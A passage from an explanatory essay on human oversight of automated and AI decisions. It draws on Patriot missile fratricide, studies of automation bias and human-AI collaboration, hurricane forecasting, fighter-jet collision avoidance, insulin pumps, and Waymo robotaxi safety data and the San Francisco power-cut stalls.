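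During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) found that the batteries' operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

The system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide whether it was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the aircraft and said that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed the rules, Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted. That wording suggests that the crew decided to fire rather than failed to use a veto. Either way, they had little other information. The task force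 wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with poor links to other air defence systems.

After that accident, commanders wanted another check before anything fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered the launchers kept on standby. This in effect replaced the veto with an approval, since no missile could launch until somebody made a launcher ready. Then radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them, but the first available one fired. The missile searched for the nonexistent target and hit the F-18 instead.

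Hawley says the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Either way, the officer was unaware of the machine's state as well as the enemy's. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unjust, because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

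The crews' trust would have been reasonable in another war. There were about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of fighting and only nine engagements of enemy missiles. Suppose the system mistook 1 friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile. That would give about two false targets alongside the nine real ones, so

2 / (2 + 9) ≈ 18%

of the targets would be friendly. Hawley counts the same proportion, two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements. In a heavy attack with 900 enemy missiles, the same error rate would make only about 0.2% of the targets friendly. This is a simplification, because some aircraft never passed near a Patriot and others passed many times. But it shows how a machine that is right about 99.995% of friendly flights can still be wrong about almost one in five of the targets it selects.

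Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley explains that Patriot worked in lower, more crowded airspace, where it was much easier to mistake one object for another. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead reduced its crews' experience and training. A general later described the operators' job to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

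The task force also blamed the system for identifying friendly aircraft, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war, so better crews would not have removed every cause. But it judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles caused damage or loss of life.

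After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its specific permission for every shot. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain that permission, so Hawley says the rule effectively took Patriot out of action. No more missiles came. Allowing automatic fire only against ballistic missiles wouldn't have saved the F-18, because the battery was already in the automatic mode for ballistic missiles and had identified the false track as one.

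The task force recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley supports better training but is less optimistic about what supervisors can do. He says an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that in many respects it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but when Hawley wrote in 2017, it had not made their training much longer.

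A veto succeeds only if the supervisor notices the problem, understands it and acts in time. If each of these happens 80% of the time when the steps before it have succeeded, the veto works in

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

of cases. A company that assumes its supervisor will stop 80% of bad decisions would then be far too optimistic, even though no single step is especially weak.

### Losing skill when AI gives the advice

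Bainbridge's operators lost practice because the machine did the work. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that people who use AI for advice often lose skills even though they still make the final decision. In their view, AI advice can unintentionally replace a person's own analysis, which makes the person a passive supervisor who may reflect and learn less.

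This is an argument about how people might lose skill, not a measurement of the loss. People may also learn from good advice, especially if they form their own view first and then see why the machine disagreed. Finding out which happens requires comparing people's unaided work before and after they have used the advice.

Even a large loss of skill takes many cases to detect. Suppose the buyer's error rate on unaided orders rises from 5% to 12%, as in the example of the second strike. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the company would need about 250 unaided orders from the earlier period and 250 from the later one. It would also need to compare the buyer with buyers who never used the planner, because the later orders might have been harder. If the company waits until it suspects a problem, it can no longer collect the earlier results.

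The random sample of orders described earlier would provide enough results in a year, but only if the buyer decides without seeing the planner's suggestion. It would also give the buyer some practice, though one order a day may not be enough. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She also knew of an automated plant where the operators switched to manual control at night when no managers were present. She thought this showed how much skill matters to workers, who want to know they could take over if they had to.

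## Whether human review of AI advice improves decisions

In many organisations, AI recommends and a person decides, as when the buyer approves or changes the planner's orders. The buyer's review is meant to make ordering safer by catching some of the planner's mistakes. However, Medical Economics warns physicians against assuming that "AI-assisted" is always the safer choice. It argues that once AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, putting a physician back in the loop tends to make outcomes worse.

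Review can help only if the buyer has information the planner lacks, such as a "broken leg" fact, or is better at some part of the judgement. The buyer must also be able to tell which recommendations are wrong and have time to correct them. At 500 orders a day, an eight-hour shift leaves less than a minute for each.

### What a reviewer has to get right

Reviewers correct some of the machine's mistakes, but they also spoil some of its good answers. Let a be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer replaces with a wrong answer. The error rate after review is

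a(1 − c) + (1 − a)f,

so review improves accuracy only when ac > (1 − a)f.

Suppose the buyer corrects half of the planner's mistakes and spoils 2% of its good orders:

| Planner's error rate | Mistakes left in | Good orders spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The buyer is equally skilled in every row, but review does harm once the planner's error rate falls below about 3.8%, because a better planner leaves fewer bad orders to correct and more good orders to spoil. If the planner is right 99% of the time, the buyer has to be 99 times as likely to correct a bad order as to spoil a good one for review to break even.

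Review also takes time, and involving the buyer costs £50 an order. In the middle row, review prevents 0.6 mistakes per 100 orders. That is worth £60 an order if a mistake costs £10,000, but only £3 if a mistake costs £500.

Bad recommendations are hard to spot because AI seldom gives a visible sign of failure. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) contrasts AI with an MRI scanner. Radiologists can see when a patient isn't holding their breath, and they pause the scan because they know the image will be inaccurate. Users of a neural network usually get no such warning when a case is unlike the training data. The network's stated confidence may not help, since tiny changes to an input can produce a wildly wrong answer with high confidence. Users are left with the system's average accuracy, which they can't use to identify which recommendations to reject.

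### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

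The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means that the combination did better:

| Comparison | Average g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 |
| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 |
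| The same, for creation tasks | 0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI advice therefore helped people, but on average the human or the AI, whichever was better, would have done better alone than the two did together. This is a high standard, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance which is better. Choosing the better one after seeing the results also slightly overstates its advantage, since part of its lead may be luck. Even so, a company that measures only whether AI helps its staff can miss that the staff are making the AI's results worse.

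In decision tasks, people chose among fixed options, while in creation tasks they produced open-ended work such as text or images. Only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, so the gain in those tasks was not significantly different from zero, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often includes routine parts, which AI can fill in once a person has supplied the idea. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

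One experiment in the collection used the same procedure for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone.

The bird result is a clear case of people improving on AI. To raise its accuracy from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 mistakes in every 100 images. The hotel result needs no such skill. People would also score 69% if they accepted the AI's answer on a random 78% of the reviews and used their own on the rest:

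0.78 × 73% + 0.22 × 55% ≈ 69%.

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review works best on tasks that people already do well, where the organisation needs the AI least.

### The same comparison with newer AI

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The three researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments that use generative AI, extracts their results and updates the averages. By October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier collection. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced this loss to g = −0.20.

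Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a score for the AI alone, so we can't tell from most of them whether the person improved on the AI. The collection also includes only peer-reviewed work, and many of its experiments probably used models that companies have since replaced. The 2024 finding was that losses occur where the AI is stronger, so better models would tend to make the problem worse.

Medical trials show the same gap. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped physicians diagnose written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those using only conventional resources. The difference was not statistically significant, yet GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.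 Lack of time doesn't seem to explain this, since physicians had an hour for up to six cases and those with GPT-4 spent under nine minutes on each.

A more likely reason is that the physicians had no information that GPT-4 lacked. Both read the same text, whereas a doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient, ask another question or notice that the notes are wrong. Trials with written cases therefore test how well doctors judge AI advice when they know nothing extra about the patient, and may underestimate what doctors contribute in practice.

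Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed trials of clinicians working with large language models and found that clinicians with AI did not consistently do better than AI alone. AI improved the quality of medical documentation, but factual error rates stayed at about 26% to 36%. Writing notes is a creation task rather than a decision task, but better notes can hide errors that later decisions depend on.

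### What professionals do with faulty advice

Automation bias means following a machine's output when available evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

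In a trial of automation bias, half the physicians received deliberate errors in three of their six recommendations. Physicians scored an average of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the faulty set, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the faulty set.

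The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included this comparison. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of correct classifications fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

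But experts may also reject more good advice. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that people with high expertise are the most reluctant to use algorithms. Replacing a junior buyer with a senior one could therefore raise both c and f, so the company can't assume its orders would improve.

Better warnings can improve decisions made with AI advice. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

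In effect, other machines showed the physicians where to look. That may work less well outside a trial. The researchers had planted the errors, and because ChatGPT had not made them itself, similar models had a good chance of detecting them. When several models share a misconception, the light may turn green for a wrong answer.

### Combining independent opinions

A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis first may never form a separate opinion. An alternative is to collect both opinions independently and combine them by a fixed rule. Suppose three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right

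0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 90%

of the time. If all three always make the same mistakes, the vote stays at 80%.

In 2025, Zöller, Berger and colleagues pooled diagnoses from physicians and five language models, using more than 2,000 written cases and 40,000 physicians' lists of possible diagnoses. Groups that included both people and AI were the most accurate, according to UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*. This is good evidence that physicians' answers contain something the models' answers lack, even when everyone reads the same case. It also suggests that ordinary review disappoints partly because of how people use advice. But pooling needs a separate human judgement on every case, so it saves no labour.

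In 2025, Lam, Calvo Latorre and colleagues found that physicians' input improved generative AI models' diagnoses of complex cases (*Human AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions*).

### What hurricane forecasters add

Hurricane forecasting is a harder test than written cases because conditions change while forecasters work. At the US National Hurricane Center, specialists compare the output of many computer models and then issue the official forecast. They began using AI models in June 2025.

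From the start of 2026 to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model predicted storm paths in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific more accurately than the official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days (Local 10, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, 2026). In 2025, the model ranked first for Atlantic storm paths and the official forecast ranked second (Local 10, *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game*, 2026).

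In both seasons, at least one individual model predicted storm paths more accurately than the official forecast, although the center's science and operations officer, Wallace Hogsett, has said that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model (National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026)). Official path forecasts did improve in 2025, with smaller errors than the recent five-year average at every range, according to ClickOrlando's *The future of forecasting* (2026). Much like the people in the meta-analyses, forecasters with AI did better than forecasters had before, but not as well as the best AI model.

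The 2026 season was also far from typical. WLRN's *Why Florida's quiet hurricane season was anything but ordinary* (2026) reports that a powerful El Niño left the Atlantic with a single hurricane, the fewest in the satellite era, while the Pacific had its most energetic season on record. DeepMind's model kept its lead in these unusual conditions, at least up to early September. The Atlantic's only hurricane, Isaias, came in October. DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed to south-eastern Louisiana, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

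Forecasters give up some accuracy for steadiness. A model may move a storm's predicted path sharply every six or twelve hours, and county officials who start an evacuation after one forecast may regret it after the next. Forecasters therefore wait to see whether a shift lasts before they follow it fully. When Hurricane Lowell passed Hawaii in September, DeepMind's path forecasts had much smaller errors overall than the official ones but jumped erratically. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner, Local 10 reports.

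Steadier forecasts are a benefit, but producing them may not require a person. A program could, for example, average each new forecast with the previous two. To find out what the specialists' judgement adds, someone would have to compare how well emergency managers decide with the official forecast and with a smoothed version of DeepMind's.

The specialists have a stronger case on storm strength, which DeepMind's model predicted no better than they did. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, explains that predicting strength takes much more detailed data than current global records provide, and that direct observations are sparse over the open ocean. In September 2026, Hurricane Polo grew from a tropical storm to Category 5, the highest category, in 24 hours. Dan Brown, who heads operations at the center, says that specialists look at live aircraft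 and satellite data to determine a storm's current structure, which an algorithm doesn't do (*AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Specialists can also learn a model's weaknesses. The European weather centre's AI model was so poor at predicting storm strength that a simple average of past storms would have done better, and a forecaster who knew this could ignore its strength forecasts. But formulas can make such corrections too. The best strength forecasts up to early September came from a program that blends several models and adjusts for their biases as it runs.

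Sometimes the AI improves the specialists' judgement. In 2025, about three days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica, DeepMind's model made them unusually confident that the storm would strengthen rapidly. According to *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025), they predicted for the first time that a Category 1 hurricane would reach Category 5.

On current evidence, human adjustment makes path forecasts less accurate on average. It may still lead to better evacuations, and people are needed to turn forecasts into warnings that the public will act on. These are reasons to employ forecasters, but they don't justify changing the predicted path whenever a specialist disagrees with the model.

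### Deciding what the reviewer is for

The company can also use the records Azevedo recommends, of the AI's answers before correction, to check whether the buyer's changes help, by comparing both figures with later sales. Only the orders that the buyer changed matter. If the buyer changes 80 orders out of 1,000, improving 45 and making 35 worse, that looks like a gain of one percentage point. But coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in ten, so the company needs a longer record before it credits the buyer with any skill.

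If the buyer almost never changes anything, review adds cost and delay but hardly any accuracy. It still provides someone to hold responsible, which some organisations need because the law requires human oversight or because customers want a person to hear their complaints. But a buyer with a minute per order and no extra information can't fairly be held responsible for each one. Judging by the research on lending teams, people may blame that buyer more than one who works without an AI. It would be fairer to make a manager responsible for the decision to use the planner, with the time and authority to check its record and switch it off.

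If the buyer's changes do harm, the company can stop the buyer from altering quantities and still use what the buyer knows. The buyer could phone suppliers and enter the expected delays, while the planner calculates the order. The buyer would then need to override the planner only for "broken leg" facts. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although other differences between the experiments might explain this.

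## Delegation that works in changing conditions, and its limits

Some machines already make decisions alone in surroundings that change from second to second. Software can pull a fighter jet away from a mountainside, adjust a diabetic patient's insulin during the night, or drive a taxi across a city. Nobody approves each decision, and often nobody could do so quickly enough. Much of these machines' safety comes from the operating conditions and fallback that designers set in advance.

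### Taking control for a few seconds

According to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a summary from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, 75% of deaths in F-16 fighters happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may have passed out, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) tracks a jet's position and motion and compares its predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. Its only response is to roll the jet upright and pull up when there is barely enough room left to recover. It then returns control to the pilot, who can also override it, according to Defence Blog. If the system fails to act, the pilot is still flying, as in a jet without it.

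The late trigger is important. Suppose a jet is 2,000 metres above the ground, diving at 200 metres a second, and needs 800 metres to pull out. The system can wait for

(2,000 − 800) / 200 = 6 seconds.

An alert pilot would normally pull up during those seconds, so the system rarely interferes with pilots who are flying low on purpose. A pilot who hasn't reacted by the end of that time probably won't. The human error rate h in the delegation rule (a − h)L < k is then close to 1, so even an imperfect machine is the better choice.

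Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in one case the system rolled the jet upright after a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. Some of the other pilots might have recovered without help, and a count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions, but that is an estimate, not a result from service.

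Test pilots flew the system before the US Air Force began installing it across the F-16 fleet, and they still test fixes for problems that appear in service. Their findings remain useful in combat because the physics and terrain are the same.

Automatic landing is a longer task with a similar design. AIN (2026) describes the first real emergency use of Garmin's system, which took over a twin turboprop when cabin pressure fell too low and landed it near Denver. The two pilots had put on oxygen masks and were conscious, but they let the system finish because of ice, mountains and poor visibility. One landing is little evidence of the system's reliability, but it does show that people may choose to leave a machine in charge even when they could take over.

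### Adjusting insulin all day

People with type 1 diabetes need to take insulin, and the right amount changes with food, exercise, sleep and illness. In a closed-loop system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, software predicts how the level will change, and a pump gives more or less insulin. The software makes decisions all day, but it can change only the dose, and only within limits. With most systems, the user still has to tell the system about meals, because injected insulin works too slowly to control the rise in glucose after a large one.

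An insulin pump cannot take back a dose, and too much insulin can kill. The software can respond to falling glucose by reducing or stopping delivery. If it loses the sensor's signal, the pump typically returns to a preset background rate and alerts the user. Stopping delivery completely is safe only for a while, because a person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill after several hours without insulin. The fallback gives the user time to act, but it works only if the user notices the alert.

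Randomised trials have generally found that people with closed-loop insulin systems keep their glucose in the target range for more of the day than people who adjust their own pumps. Feedback is unusually good in this setting because a sensor that takes a reading every five minutes provides 288 results a day, so a badly chosen setting can show up within a day or two. A buyer who places one large order a month would need 24 years to get 288 results.

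### How driverless taxis compare with human drivers

A Waymo driverless taxi has much more freedom than an insulin pump. It has cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Once a passenger books a trip, the car chooses its own route, speed and manoeuvres within a service area. If it can't determine what to do, it can request information from a remote assistant, a person who doesn't take over the driving. If it still can't continue, it stops, preferably out of the way of traffic.

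By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety page, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. There were about 3 of these serious crashes, where the company would have expected 58. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, even with so few crashes. If the true average for that distance were 9, about the top of the 95% confidence interval, it would still be roughly 85% below the human figure.

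For this comparison, Waymo counts the crashes it must report to the federal government, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and mileage from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes, because people don't report an estimated 32% of them to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles.

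The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund, provided an independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with unreported crashes differently. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard, including the uncertain cases. Of the crashes that did, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

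| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Any that a person would report to the police |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 1.28 |
| Human crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 4.06 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 68% lower |

The institute's figure is less certain because it comes from fewer miles, but its 95% range is still 60% to 75% lower. Results varied by city, from 76% lower in Phoenix to 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

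Waymo's estimated safety advantage depends heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the rate at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes unreported crashes and gives extra weight to the busy streets where its taxis drive, while Teoh and colleagues' figure averages police-reported crashes over the whole urban area. Waymo's injury crash rate in the city was about 76% below even the lower benchmark, but that estimate is based on only about five crashes.

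About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's sample were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. That can't explain the whole result, because the cars also had fewer crashes of all kinds. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often.

Both comparisons include human drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. This is the right standard for judging whether a taxi makes the streets safer than they are now, but it doesn't show that the taxi drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo also hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. At the rate in the institute's data, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles, so a difference of two or three could be chance.

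### Roads outside the record

All these figures are for ordinary streets, so they couldn't show how the cars would cope with freeways. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 taxis because some had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones. It had already paused freeway rides in four cities to improve the software. By November its cars were on freeways again, and three drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from all the state's freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo says the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions.

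Another car tried to pass police officers who were weaving across a freeway to slow the traffic behind them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that drivers who have never seen this manoeuvre still understand it, because driving is social as well as rule-based. Waymo has since stopped using freeways nationwide and issued another recall, which also covers junctions where someone directs traffic by hand.

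Narrowing the operating conditions is useful because it keeps the rest of the service running, but it protects people only if the car, or someone watching it, can detect when the car has crossed a limit. Freeways are easy to exclude because they are on the map. Construction zones and floods are harder to exclude because they can appear overnight, which is why Waymo also paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May after its cars entered flooded streets.

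### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car may first request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. The company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they worked in smaller power cuts, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

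The system worked for several hours, and over the day the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began arriving much faster than usual. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. In a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Not all of these stops were at dark lights, and after more than 96% of them the car drove on by itself.

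The longer stops caused serious trouble. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records that a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and that another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city found reports of 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most came after Waymo had suspended the service, which stopped new rides but didn't move the cars that were already stuck.

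The harm from stalled taxis may not appear in crash figures, because a taxi that delays an ambulance may do great harm without hitting anything. The city says it can't separate the taxis' effect from that of the power cut, and its staff had more urgent work than recording stalled cars, so nobody knows the full extent of the harm.

### Why the fallback ran out of people

Waymo had 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That can be plenty as long as the cars need help at different times. Suppose each car asks for help once every two hours and each answer takes a minute. At any moment the number of assistants at work will average

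3,000 / 120 = 25.

If the requests are independent, this number will usually stay between about 15 and 35 and practically never reach 70. The company could run the service for years without seeing its fallback fail.

Now suppose a power cut makes 800 cars in one city ask for help after every six minutes of driving. The other 2,200 cars still keep about 18 assistants busy, which leaves 52 for the city. They can answer 52 requests a minute, but 800 moving cars would make about 133. A queue forms and grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest make only 52 requests a minute. Each car then gets an answer once every

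800 / 52 ≈ 15 minutes.

It drives for six of those minutes and waits at a junction for the other nine. Apart from the number of assistants and the size of the fleet, these figures are invented to show how a team that is normally less than half busy can leave cars stranded when one event affects them all.

Stopping may not be safe for a fleet even when it is safe for one machine. A single car that stops when it is unsure avoids a collision and holds up a few people, but when hundreds stop at junctions, they block traffic. Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants might have needed to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the company treats every car as a separate case.

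Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, an automation researcher and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More staff would help, but in the example the company would need about 150 assistants instead of 70, and most would have little to do on a normal day. Reducing the number of questions the cars ask is cheaper. If each car asked only once every 30 minutes, 800 cars would make about 27 requests a minute, which the 52 available assistants could handle.

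A warehouse that tells its planner to refer doubtful orders to the buyer has the same weakness. If 2% of 500 daily orders are doubtful, the buyer gets 10 to review. If a port strike makes 60% doubtful, the buyer gets 300, which would take 25 hours at five minutes each. The company needs to decide beforehand what happens to an order that nobody has time to review. For example, the planner might place a smaller order that the company can cancel.

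### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark a region as having a power cut, which gives its cars the context they lacked. A Waymo director told ABC7 News that in a regional power cut the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026).

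These changes address the cause of the queue, but they also give the cars more authority in an emergency, since the cars now cross some junctions where they would once have asked for confirmation. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they can do so safely, but a person may have confirmed some of those crossings, and the company hasn't said how many. Waymo could find out whether the check was useful by looking at how often an assistant told a car not to go.

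Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like a failure of operational management, not of the software in the cars. The city's records support this view. During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had already called Waymo's hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Since July 2026, state law has required operators to give emergency crews a line that reaches a person within 30 seconds.

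San Francisco wants regulators to require companies to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow and to test those plans in exercises with the city. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the current rule-making. The city has the stronger argument, because doubling the fleet can double the number of cars that one event stops, even if each car performs as well as before.

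Waymos were stranded together again in July 2026, when holiday traffic in San Francisco was so heavy that idling cars ran out of power and blocked the road for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). A message about dark traffic lights would not have helped these cars. The general remedy is to identify what the whole fleet depends on, such as electricity, phone networks, maps or clear roads, and test what happens when each one fails everywhere at once.

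### Which other decisions are suitable

Auto GCAS and insulin pumps choose from very few actions. Taxis choose from many, but they work in a limited area, and sensors show within moments whether a manoeuvre has gone as planned. All three have something fairly safe to do when they can't continue, at least for a while, and a long record under the conditions in which they work. Some business, medical and public decisions have similar features:

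| Decision | Range of actions | When mistakes show | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a suspicious card payment | Very small | Minutes if the payment was genuine, weeks if it was fraud | Ask the customer |
| Reorder printer paper | Small | Days | Place the usual order |
| Enter a new market | Large | Years | Stay out, if rivals allow time |
| Adjust insulin | Small | Minutes to hours | Return to the preset rate |
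| Choose a cancer treatment | Large | Months or years | Often none, because waiting does harm |
| Time traffic lights | Small | Minutes | Use a fixed schedule |
| Order a hurricane evacuation | Small | Days | None, because both leaving and staying carry risks |

Card payments, paper orders, insulin and traffic lights are good candidates for delegation, provided the machine has also passed long tests in the conditions it will meet. A short list of actions isn't enough to make a decision suitable for delegation. An official deciding whether to evacuate a county may have only two options, but few hurricanes reach any one county, and nobody can observe what would have happened under the other option.

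These features matter more than the field a decision belongs to. A hospital could let software adjust insulin but not choose a cancer treatment, and a city could let it time traffic lights but not decide who must leave home. However, these features don't determine whether delegation is fair. Deciding who qualifies for a benefit may involve few possible actions and thousands of past cases, but a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for food. That person may never appeal, so the mistake may not show up in the records.

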